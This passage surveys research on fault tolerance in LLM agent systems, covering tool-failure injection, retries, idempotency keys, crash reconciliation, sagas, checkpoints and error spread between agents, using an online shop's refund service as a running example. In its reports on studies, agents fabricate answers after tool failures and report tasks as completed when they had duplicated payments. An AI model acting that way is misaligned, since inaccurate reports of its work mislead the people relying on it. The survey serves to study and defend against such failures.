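Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also injected tool faults, with a probability of 20 percent per call, and most of their models lost little accuracy. The two results seem to conflict, but the Princeton agents met far fewer faults than that setting suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only

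0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2 percent of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would meet a fault in about 19 percent of runs. With MCP-Injector, 88 percent of the runs with faults switched on had at least one.

The Princeton faults were also easier to handle. Each affected only one call, so the agent could retry it. Nine in ten were timeouts or explicit errors, and none produced a believable false value.

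A third experiment comes from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents ToolMaze, a test with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Nine models attempted the same tasks with four kinds of fault. The false values were ones common sense should reject, such as a negative price or a completed payment without a transaction number. The table shows how often the models recovered on average when their instructions warned them that tools might fail. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another way, or stopped when the task had become impossible.

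| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| False value | 28% | 18% |

With the same models and tasks, making an explicit error permanent cut recovery by more than half. This supports the idea that error persistence is a main reason the Princeton and MCP-Injector results differ.

Model strength explains less of the variation in recovery. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, recovered from 81 percent of transient explicit errors, compared with about 90 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models had a larger advantage on permanent errors, where Gemini recovered in 53 percent of cases and the Qwen model in 26 percent. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from several developers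 are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they suggest that larger models recover somewhat better.

The studies also define success differently. The Princeton tests checked for the right answer or the right final state of a database. In the MCP-Injector experiment, an agent scored zero on every measure after it reported that its map tool was unavailable and offered to try another approach. An agent with no working tools can hardly give a better response, so part of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 comes from scoring honest failures low. ToolMaze, by contrast, counts stopping as a success when no other route exists.

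No study has run the same models and harness through both injectors, so how much each cause contributes to the gap is unknown. The number and persistence of the faults are well-supported explanations, but the effects of the particular models and frameworks are still guesses.

### Finding another way

ToolMaze also shows which kinds of replanning are hard. With ordinary instructions and a permanent explicit error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 55 percent of tasks when a direct substitute for the broken tool was available, 23 percent when the only alternative was a different chain of several tools, and 6 percent when there was no alternative and it should have stopped. In one example, a model carried on with the later steps after an earlier one had failed. In the refund service, this would mean sending money without having seen the order.

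Instructions that warned of tool failures raised these three figures to 70, 35 and 21 percent. They told the model to check whether returned data made sense, to consider other combinations of tools, and to stop and report if a step was impossible. For false values that a retry would have corrected, Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 28 percent and Gemini's from 7 to 43. But those values were obviously wrong. Agents would probably catch fewer plausible errors, such as a price of 80 euros instead of 40.

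### Defenses and their costs

**Schema validation** lets the harness reject a reply with missing fields or wrong types before the model reads it. Of the faults in the MCP-Injector mix, it could catch the 4 percent that produce invalid output, but would miss most of the 15 percent that keep the format and change the content. It can also reject a useful reply because of a harmless change, such as a renamed field that the model would have understood.

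The shop can add rules about the values themselves, for example that a refund can't exceed the original payment. The guard in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* withholds any value that breaks an exact rule of this kind. Someone has to write these rules, and a wrong value that breaks none of them still gets through.

**Time limits** keep an unresponsive tool from blocking a run. A long limit keeps customers waiting, but one that is too short cuts off calls that would have succeeded. For example, a ten-second limit would cut off an order lookup that takes twelve seconds on a busy day.

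Bounded retries work well against brief faults, but against permanent ones they only add calls and waiting time. If each attempt fails independently 20 percent of the time, three attempts leave 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of calls unsuccessful. The harness should wait longer after each failure, for example one second and then two, to give an overloaded server time to recover. A small random variation in the delay keeps many agents from all retrying at the same moment.

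The harness therefore has to identify which errors are temporary, and the wording of an error is an unreliable way to tell. Woo and colleagues wrote software that classified errors by their text and advised the model to retry, correct the call or stop. It raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. But its advice was right for only 30 percent of these errors. A comparison program that was given the exact type of each fault did another 17 to 19 points better. Servers could provide much of this information by marking their errors as temporary or permanent.

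Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose the agent tries a lookup three times. For each of those tries, the harness sends the request to the MCP server up to three times, and for each request, the server contacts the order system up to three times. During an outage, one lookup then causes

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

calls to the order system. At ten seconds per call, the customer waits four and a half minutes, not counting the delays between attempts. Thirty cases at once would produce 810 calls, just when the order system is least able to handle them.

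Developers can cause this by accident, because some frameworks already include retries. Google's agent framework, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. Developers can avoid the problem by letting only one layer retry, or by giving all layers a shared limit on attempts and time.

**A circuit breaker** stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Once recent failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens and rejects new calls without contacting the service. After a set pause, it lets a trial call through. If that call succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the pause starts again. In the refund service, a breaker shared by all cases could open after five failed lookups and immediately report the outage to the other cases.

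But a breaker also rejects calls that would have worked. If one agent has an expired access key, its failures could cut off every other agent, unless the breaker counts failures separately for each key. A breaker also doesn't stop false values, since these arrive as successful replies. Neither Iannillo and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested circuit breakers, so the case for using them with agents rests mainly on their long use in ordinary distributed software.

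**Fallback tools** help most when one tool can directly replace another, as the ToolMaze results show. The records agent could read prices from the warehouse database while the order system is down. The shop then has to maintain both sources and keep them consistent, or the fallback may return last month's price. A fallback also fails if it depends on the same thing that broke the first tool, such as a network connection or an expired key.

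**Honest refusal** is the last resort when the agent can't get a trustworthy result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that adding one sentence to the instructions can cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. The sentence works if it tells the model what it may do instead of answering. In the tests of *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1 to 18.2 percent when the model was allowed to answer "cannot be determined".

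The effect of a message also depends on where the harness puts it. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors when it saw the ordinary error message. When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the history and described it in a note that advised stopping, the model stopped only 2 percent of the time. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model always stopped. A change that makes one model more likely to retry can keep another from stopping when it should, so developers need to test error messages on the model they use.

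Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked the agent's work against the tools' output and flagged what to correct. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and confident false answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent, or about one in nine runs with a fault. When the agent refuses instead, the customer still has no refund and a clerk must take over the case. An agent that refuses too readily will also hand over cases that a second attempt would have solved.

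## Interrupted actions, retries and restarts

The payment agent asks the payment provider to refund 40 euros for the broken lamp, and no reply arrives within the time limit. The request may have been lost, the provider may have paid but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in the provider's queue and about to be paid. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases. If it sends the request again, the customer may get 80 euros. If it assumes the refund succeeded, the customer may get nothing. If it stops, nobody at the shop knows whether the money went out.

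Repeating a failed lookup only takes extra time, because a lookup changes nothing in the outside world. When an action does change something, the result of a retry depends heavily on whether the interruption came before or after the change. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 business tasks in pairs, once normally and once with one interrupted action, and counted only pairs in which the normal run succeeded. The harness repeated any failed call up to three times. With two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, runs recovered from 78 percent of interruptions that came before the outside system had changed anything. They recovered from 21 percent when the change had gone through and only the reply was missing. Failures in this second group usually happened because the retry made the change twice. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks, and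 its 95 percent interval runs from 28 to 85 percentage points.

### Checking before retrying

As a precaution, an agent can ask the provider whether the refund exists before sending it again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works, using six simulated services, including billing and email, and a hidden ledger that recorded every change. It tested nine models in a total of 25,930 runs with faults such as lost replies and delayed requests.

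When the request had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent. When the request was still on its way, the strong models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original also went through. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74 percent, because no error alerted the agent. In 90 percent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

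These figures may make the agents look more reliable than they are, because every instruction asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that request, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent on faults where a check could have shown whether the action had already happened.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always manages to complete the refund within a time T if its first request never arrives. It can do so only by sending a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request does arrive, but takes effect after a delay δ, and that new payments show up in the provider's records after a lag λ. If

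δ > T + λ,

every check before the second request gives the same answer as if the first had disappeared. The agent therefore acts the same way and sends the second request, and the customer gets both payments.

The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long, plus the lag, before checking, but few providers document a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, an agent that waited two minutes acted exactly once in 99 percent of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait raised the share to only 84 percent, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

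An unreliable way to check whether an action went through can lead to more duplicates than no check at all. The strong models duplicated about 30 percent of the unprotected actions they could look up, compared with 13 percent of the actions they had no way to look up. When they had no lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the correct answer, though a real shop clerk might not.

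### Making a retry safe

In a safer design, the harness gives the refund a stable identifier before the first attempt, such as "order 7315, lamp 1, refund", and uses it for every attempt. Each intended action needs its own identifier. Sah and colleagues computed the identifier from the task and the content of the request, which reproduces the same identifier after a crash but can also give two separate refunds the same one. If both lamps arrive broken and the shop refunds 40 euros for each, the two requests may be identical, and the provider would then ignore the second.

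The harness then writes the intended action to storage that survives a crash and marks it as "in flight" before sending the request. If it sent the request first, a crash before the write could leave a payment missing from the shop's own data.

The request includes the identifier as an idempotency key. An action is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is already idempotent. Sending 40 euros is not, but the provider can make it idempotent by storing the key with the result of the first request and returning that result whenever the key arrives again. This also works for delayed and duplicated requests, because every copy has the same key.

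An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only if the provider handles it properly. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a provider that compares new requests only with finished payments. If a retry arrives while the first request is pending, the provider finds no match and pays. The first request then completes without another check, and the customer gets the money twice. To prevent this, the provider must reserve the key as soon as the first request arrives.

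Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company may delete a key after 24 hours and then treats a request with that key as new. Keys for Chargebee's billing service last only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. If the harness crashes on Friday evening and retries on Monday morning, it could pay twice under either rule. Stripe also returns an error if a known key arrives with different parameters, so an agent that misreads the order on its second attempt and asks for 80 euros would get an error instead of a second payment.

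Once the reply arrives, the harness marks the refund as complete and stores the provider's transaction number. If the agent requests the same refund again, the harness returns the stored result without contacting the provider.

After a crash, the harness goes through the actions still marked "in flight" and asks the provider whether each took effect. This is called reconciliation. What it has to do depends on when the crash happened:

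| Moment of the crash | What the harness's record shows | What the harness does after restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Before it recorded the intent | Nothing | Starts the refund as a new action |
| After it recorded the intent, before the provider paid | In flight | Finds no payment and sends the request again with the same key |
| After the provider paid, before it recorded completion | In flight | Finds the payment and marks the refund as complete |
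| After it recorded completion | Complete | Returns the stored result |

The two crashes in the middle leave the same record, so the harness has to check with the provider to tell them apart. But a "not found" reply doesn't prove that nothing happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier request may still be pending, or that a finished change may not be visible yet. With a valid key, the harness can retry anyway. If the key has expired or the provider doesn't support keys, the harness should wait or hand the case to a clerk. Liu and colleagues count an unjustified retry as a mistake even if it causes no duplicate.

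### How much keys help, and how often they exist

In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. When Li made all eleven accept keys, agents used them in 98 percent of runs without any other help, and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that mishandled the keys. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent no key the first time, and 68 percent of these retries caused duplicates. In two more, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. A harness that assigns the keys itself avoids both mistakes.

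Sah and colleagues made a similar change to their tasks. Agents recovered from 33 percent of lost replies when only some services recognized keys, and from 97 percent, without causing any duplicates, when all of them did.

Tool descriptions often don't specify whether a harness can rely on this. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. Many carry standard labels about their behavior, but these are coarse hints that can't fully express what safe recovery depends on, such as whether an effect occurred or whether a later action can compensate for it.

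Automatic retries do harm if a service has no keys. When Li added a common kind of software that repeats failed calls before the model receives an error, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. Another safeguard checked before each retry whether the action had already taken effect, and notified the model of this check. One of the strongest models, gpt-6-sol, then asked the operator for help less often and relied on the check, which couldn't detect delayed requests. Its duplicate rate on those requests rose from 50 to 71 percent.

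### Preventing duplicates and recovering

A harness can prevent duplicate payments and still be unable to determine what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) built a runtime with all the safeguards described above, compared it with three simpler designs, and switched off parts of the full runtime to see what each contributed.

The inputs were 96 stored model responses from 24 invented cases. Each contained a request to add an alert, create or update a ticket, or move a case from one state to another. No model ran during the tests, so every design received the same requests. The target system kept a log of what it had done, separate from the runtime's records.

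Xu injected ten kinds of fault. Three were crashes, which occurred after the runtime had recorded its intent, just before the action took effect, or just after it took effect. The others were invalid permissions, lost or delayed replies, failures to save evidence, failures to record completion, pauses and forced stops, repeated requests, and tampering with the evidence. Xu ran 7,513 trials on a Windows machine and the same number on a Linux machine, and the counts below are the same on both.

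| Design compared with the full one | Outcome | That design | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler designs | Repeated effects after a crash or repeated request | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Full design without its action records | Effects with no completion record | 170 of 170 | 0 of 170 |
| Full design without its action records | Successful recoveries | 200 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
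| Full design without reconciliation | Crashes after the effect whose outcome stayed unknown | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The design without reconciliation caused no duplicates in these tests, but it never detected that its actions had succeeded. In the refund service, the customer would receive the correct 40 euros, but the ticket would stay open. A clerk would then have to look up the payment by hand and might send a second payment under a new key.

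Some actions can't take effect twice, even if the request is sent again. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, each simpler design repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 all changed the state of a case, and the target accepted the change only if the case was still in the expected earlier state, so the second request failed. A shop could use the same kind of condition in its own database, for example by allowing a ticket to move to "refund sent" only once.

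The full design ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, completing 42 operations per second instead of 319 on Linux and 3 instead of 21 on Windows. A design with only durable permissions and an ordinary log ran at about half the speed of the simplest one. Xu didn't time the safeguards separately, so it's unclear how much each one slows the full design. The typical extra delay on Windows was 91 milliseconds, which would matter little to an agent that waits several seconds for a model, but the slowest operations took more than a second longer.

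The safeguards can also block work. Xu's runtime does not mark an action complete until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, even though the runtime had already sent them to the target. A shop using such a runtime has to decide in advance whether to stop issuing refunds when its disk is full.

The experiment gives good evidence about how these mechanisms work, but little about how often they would help in practice. It used one computer at a time and a target that Xu had built to honor the keys. The 7,513 trials reuse 24 cases, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent trials would. The Windows and Linux machines received the same inputs, so their agreement shows that the program behaves consistently. The simpler designs had no recovery code, so they were bound to do badly at recovery. Switching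 off parts of the full design is a fairer test, but Xu removed four functions together with the action records, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Actions that stop halfway

Keys protect single requests, but many jobs consist of several requests. Sah and colleagues interrupted four such jobs partway through, including a database change and a large file upload. Neither plain retries nor a key on each call recovered any of them. Checking the state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26 percent, but all the recoveries came from one job, a cloud deployment, where the harness could detect which part was finished. In another job, the interrupted program had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the harness had no permitted way to remove it.

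Such jobs can be run as a saga, an approach that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. Suppose the refund service has to book a return label for the broken lamp, add the lamp to the list of expected returns, send the money and email the customer, in that order. If the provider finally rejects the payment, the harness undoes the completed steps in reverse, taking the lamp off the list and then cancelling the label.

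Agents may choose their actions as they go, which makes it harder to know which compensation fits. *POLAR* (2026) describes two solutions. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions carried out so far, which a separate agent uses to undo them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticizes the first approach because the model may invent a compensating tool call or give it the wrong inputs. The harness can avoid that risk for known tools by storing a tested compensation for each one.

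A compensation is another action in the outside world. As Zhu, Chen and colleagues note, it needs its own permission and can fail or time out like the original, so it also needs an identifier and a record. It also doesn't erase what happened before it. For example, a customer charged twice may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived.

Some effects can't be compensated. The shop can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't erase what the customer has already read. It can ask a customer to return an extra 40 euros, but the customer may refuse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last kind. It also makes sense to leave these actions until every step that might fail has succeeded,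 so the refund service should send its email last.

Rollback mechanisms are rare in research on agents that keep a memory across tasks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of 435 works.

After a failure, the harness may have to choose between checking, waiting, retrying, compensating and asking a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested how well two locally run models make this choice, giving them the same evidence about interrupted jobs with and without a recommended next action from a planning program. The models brought 30 of 58 cases to a provably safe finish with the recommendation and 9 without it. In a separate test without language models, simple fixed rules and the planner each finished 28 of 37 cases. This suggests that ordinary software can make many of these decisions, at least if it has an accurate description of how the outside services behave. The study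 supplied that description, which might not be available in real use.

### Checkpoints and what they leave out

An agent can also lose its own progress in a crash, unless it can resume from a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes checkpoints for agents that work on files. Each checkpoint combines the model's context with a snapshot of the working folder. To restore one, the software deletes files created since the checkpoint, reverses changes to existing files and brings back any that were deleted.

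*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a harness can always roll back, from its effects elsewhere, which the harness can roll back only in part. Restoring the context without undoing those effects can duplicate an action. If the harness restores a checkpoint from just before a refund, the agent's context no longer includes the payment, so the agent may send it again. The record of outside actions must therefore stay separate from the state that the harness rolls back.

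Ordinary workflow software faces the same limit. Microsoft's Durable Functions restores an interrupted program by replaying a log of its earlier results. A formal proof shows that this recovery works, but *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that part of the proof excludes calls to outside services, because repeating a call can have a visible second effect.

### Restarts in containers

Many agent systems lose their checkpoints in an ordinary restart. Mastouri and colleagues found a mismatch between LangGraph and container platforms such as Docker that explains why. The platforms are designed for disposable containers, with anything valuable stored outside them, while LangGraph is designed to continue conversations and unfinished runs later. Neither set of documentation explains how to combine the two.

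To find these unstated obligations, the researchers used a language model to pair potentially conflicting statements from the two sets of documentation. Two of the researchers checked the 45 candidates, kept 34 and merged them into 14 obligations. Four concern saved state (for example, keeping it when a container is replaced), and eight concern running work (for example, making repeated actions harmless). The last two cover users waiting for output and outside resources that continue to cost money.

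Most of the 37.4 percent of systems that would lose their state on a restart had no permanent storage. The rest had a database but didn't use it for the agent's state. Of the 56 systems that pause for human approval, 23 would lose the paused run in a restart. In the refund service, a large refund waiting for a clerk's approval would disappear.

Saving an agent's state doesn't by itself restart interrupted work. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run, though 28 of those 54 saved their state. A customer's case could sit in the database marked "in progress" with no agent working on it.

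Planned shutdowns often fail too. The researchers could assess eight deployments of LangGraph's production server, and all eight had kept Docker's ten-second shutdown limit, although the server's own limit is 180 seconds. Docker would therefore cut off a run that needed a minute to finish.

The team tested its predictions on 12 running systems, sometimes holding back the model's reply so that the interruption came in the middle of a run. Of the 16 predicted failures, 14 occurred. The other two were predicted for the same system, whose ready-made container image included safeguards that weren't in its public code. All seven predictions of correct behavior that gave a clear result also held.

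When recovery succeeded, it again created a risk of duplicate actions. On two systems, the server resumed interrupted runs by repeating the whole interrupted step, including the call to the model. If that step had already sent a refund, the agent could send it again, and a key computed from the request's wording might not catch the repeat if the model worded the request differently. Mastouri and colleagues found 87 systems that act on the outside world and either resume or retry their work. The code of these systems is not enough to determine whether a repeat would be harmless.

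Developers often repair these faults only in part. Among 39,261 code changes and reports, the researchers identified 122 repairs, 42 of which didn't fully solve the problem. Of 13 repairs meant to let work finish before a shutdown, 11 started the process correctly but left the ten-second limit in place. Of 23 meant to deal with interrupted runs, 11 were incomplete, and eight of those only reported the interruption. Most repairs changed only the application's code, although some problems also needed a change to the platform's settings.

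The percentages describe public Python LangGraph projects with at least ten GitHub stars, so commercial systems may do better or worse. The researchers chose the 12 test systems to cover as many obligations as possible. The results from those systems support the predictions made from code but can't show how often agents fail in daily use.

### When agents choose their own actions

The refund service has one tool that sends money, so its harness can attach a key to every payment. *Agent Mesh* describes a platform where this was much harder. Its agents write, test and repair software, and its operators recorded 147 incidents. An orchestrator delegates a task to an agent, which decides as it works what files to write, packages to install and programs to run. Developers can't assign a key to each effect in advance because they don't know what the effects will be.

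The platform contained most of the damage by giving each agent a temporary copy of the project. It copied changes back only if they were in permitted places, so an agent that crashed halfway left the original untouched. But one log of published events was outside these temporary copies. Over four hours, six attempts at the same task left 21 events in it. A test that expected exactly one event also counted those from earlier attempts, so it failed even though the program under test had worked correctly each time.

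The protection also did not cover package installations, some database writes or paid calls to model providers. The platform did prevent duplicates among its own recovery actions. It stored each one under a key based on the failure and the chosen repair, and the database rejected a second entry with the same key. This worked because the developers had anticipated that kind of action, but nobody had listed the kind of event that was left over.

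Replaying a run doesn't solve this problem, because ordinary recovery software assumes that a program given the same inputs will do the same thing again. An agent may return to the right point in its task and then choose different actions, so the earlier keys no longer match what it does. *Agent Mesh* proposes a general record of effects, based on what changed rather than on which request changed it, but that record hasn't been built.

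This seems to conflict with Li's finding that keys prevent nearly all duplicates because the two studies looked at different kinds of tools. Each of Li's tools made a known type of change, and the service behind it could detect a repeated request. A tool that runs code the agent has just written may change anything that code can reach, and one key on the tool call can't keep all of those changes from being repeated. A shop that wants safe retries therefore has a reason to give its payment agent a tool that only issues refunds, instead of letting it write its own scripts to call the provider's interface.

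## Lost messages and the spread of errors between agents

The records agent tells the next agent that one of the two lamps in order 7315 arrived broken. If the message or a line of it is lost, the next agent lacks a fact it needs. The message may also arrive intact but be false, because the records agent misread the order. Sending a second copy by another route helps against lost messages, but it can also spread false ones.

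### Messages damaged in transit

Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs, most of them with a deliberately damaged message. They used three models and 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. A program between sender and receiver changed only the message, which was a request to an agent, a result from a tool, or evidence passed on for checking.

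The researchers repeated the tasks in three layouts. Each has a worker, which does the task and produces the evidence.

| Layout | Path of the evidence | Success with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From the worker to a verifier, then to an agent that makes the final decision | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | From the worker back to the supervisor that assigned the task, which checks the evidence and decides | 3.2% |
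| Flat | As in the sequential layout, plus a direct copy from the worker to the deciding agent | 53.0% |

Task difficulty doesn't explain the low figures. When a message was damaged, the sequential and hierarchical layouts failed on about 97 percent of the tasks that had succeeded without a fault. The flat layout failed on 37 to 62 percent, depending on the model.

Better models made little difference, because a model can't use evidence that never reached it. Zhou and colleagues compared results on the 1,408 cases that were run with all nine combinations of model and layout. Switching to the flat layout fixed 19.3 to 27.0 percent of the failures, while switching to another model fixed 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

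Much of the flat layout's lead came from where the faults were placed. In the main experiment, five of the six kinds of fault affected the evidence on its way to the verifier, and the program never interfered with the direct copy. When that evidence message was lost, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence to copy, the difference was less than one point. A team that added a second route could therefore expect a large gain only for messages that the route duplicates.

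### Whether the information can still be found

A lost message does less harm if an agent can get the same information again. In the website administration tasks, the worker reads tables from a site in a loop. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which one of these tables disappeared. In 82 of them, the worker received another table later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the finished evidence disappeared instead, the loop had already ended, no agent called a tool again, and every run failed.

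In the refund service, the records agent can repeat a lookup if the order record gets lost on its way back. But if its finished note to the checking agent gets lost, the records agent may already have stopped, and the checking agent then needs its own access to the order system.

An agent also has no reason to recheck some damaged messages. Of the 8,335 failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning that the run continued without an immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 percent when part of a message was missing and 26.3 percent when its content was altered. It was zero when the evidence never came or came too late, because the work stops when a message is missing but continues when one is shortened.

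The 76.2 percent partly reflects a strict definition of failure. In one task, the verifier accepted a message that was missing three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence no longer supported it. This strictness is reasonable for a refund, since the shop could not justify paying even the correct amount without a record of the broken lamp.

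The second route hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6 percent of sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat ones. The flat layout prevented so many other failures that silent ones made up about half of those that remained.

Zhou and colleagues tested two repairs. The first, resending messages and discarding duplicates, raised success from 0 to 100 percent for lost and duplicated messages but did little for damaged evidence. The second, checking evidence for required content and fetching it again if the check failed, raised success from 55.6 to 100 percent for incomplete messages. Corrupted evidence had to be read again from the source, because forwarding another copy repeated the error. None of the 18 sequential runs recovered when the fault also affected the new reading.

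### When a false claim arrives intact

No delivery check can help if the records agent itself writes "both lamps broken". Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how such a claim spreads. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t. In the next round,

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

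The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the probability that one such message leads agent i to adopt the claim, and δ is the probability that an agent drops a claim it has adopted. The first term is the chance that the agent keeps an old error, and the second is the chance that it picks up a new one.

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, and the payment agent is certain that both lamps broke. If the checking agent reads only the payment agent's messages, it believes the claim with probability 0.5 in the first round and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.70, in the second. Suppose it also reads messages from the intake agent, which holds the same false belief. The chance that it rejects both messages is 0.5 × 0.5, so it believes the claim with probability 0.75 in the first round and about 0.86 in the second.

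While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the table of connections, which is large when many agents read each other. If all four refund agents read each other, ρ is 3 and βρ is 1.5, so the model predicts spread however readily agents drop the claim. In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 and the condition is never met, although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

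Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted it, even in some systems with a dedicated reviewer. In layouts where one agent coordinates the rest, a claim that began with the coordinator reached all agents, while one that began with a single worker reached 10 percent of them in LangGraph and 16 percent in CrewAI.

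The notice had an unusual advantage because the researchers put it in the first agent's basic instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. Plain false claims in ordinary messages spread much less often, reaching the final result in at most 3.3 percent of runs with LangChain and in 5 to 47 percent with the framework MetaGPT, depending on the task. An agent's offhand mistake may therefore be less likely to spread than an outdated company policy in its instructions.

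The formula also describes past runs better than it predicts new ones. The fitted value of β was 0.37 where all agents could talk to each other and 0.92 in a chain, even though β is supposed to describe how easily agents accept a claim and the formula accounts for layout separately. A team therefore can't measure β in one layout and use it to choose a different layout.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors take more work to fix when the correction comes late. Agents had produced 1.0 round of work based on the error when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. But this measure counts the work done before the correction, so it rises almost automatically the later the correction comes. It measures how much there is to redo, not whether agents resist a late correction.

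### Predicting the spread from single agents

Real agents differ in how they respond to errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures each agent separately. It runs the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how much the content of each agent's input and output has changed, for four types of error. About 100 of these measurements per agent give a stable estimate of how much of a change that agent passes on.

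REPA then combines the estimates along the path of the messages. Simplified to one type of error, suppose a false order record changes the records agent's input by 0.8. If that agent passes on half of the change, the payment agent nine tenths and the checking agent a quarter, the predicted change in the final result is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.09.

Where an agent reads several messages, the method adds up their weighted contributions.

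Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six layouts with three Qwen models. They compared the predicted order of conditions, from least to most affected, with the measured order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that predicted the final result directly from the planted error. But REPA's predictions of the size of the change were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. REPA is therefore useful for finding the most vulnerable layout, but it predicts poorly how much damage an error will do there.

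The measurements also help to find a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, picking the agent with the largest local change identified the faulty one 43 percent of the time. REPA, which first subtracts the part of the change that each agent inherited from others, identified it 77 percent of the time. In the refund service, this could keep the shop from blaming the payment agent for an amount that the records agent got wrong.

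### Extra routes need independent sources

Zhou and colleagues' results support adding routes, but in Xie and colleagues' formula each extra route gives the receiver another chance to adopt a false claim. Suppose each route loses 5 percent of messages independently and β, the chance of adopting a false claim from one route, is 0.5. Adding a second route cuts the chance of losing the message entirely from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but raises the chance that the receiver adopts a false claim from 50 to 75 percent.

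Having two routes can protect against an error or reinforce it, depending on whether the error arises after or before the routes divide. If a message is corrupted on one route, the other still carries the correct version. In this situation the flat layout beat the sequential one by 42 points. If the records agent misreads the order before the routes divide, both carry its mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation to the checking agent.

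The second route is therefore better if it starts from a different source. The checking agent could read the receipt from the payment provider and the price from the order system, instead of another copy of the other agents' notes. The shop also needs a rule for what happens when the two routes disagree. In a smaller test of the flat layout, every run with a fault reached the right result, but in 97.2 percent of them an agent had accepted faulty evidence. The right results depended on the deciding agent having the undamaged copy.

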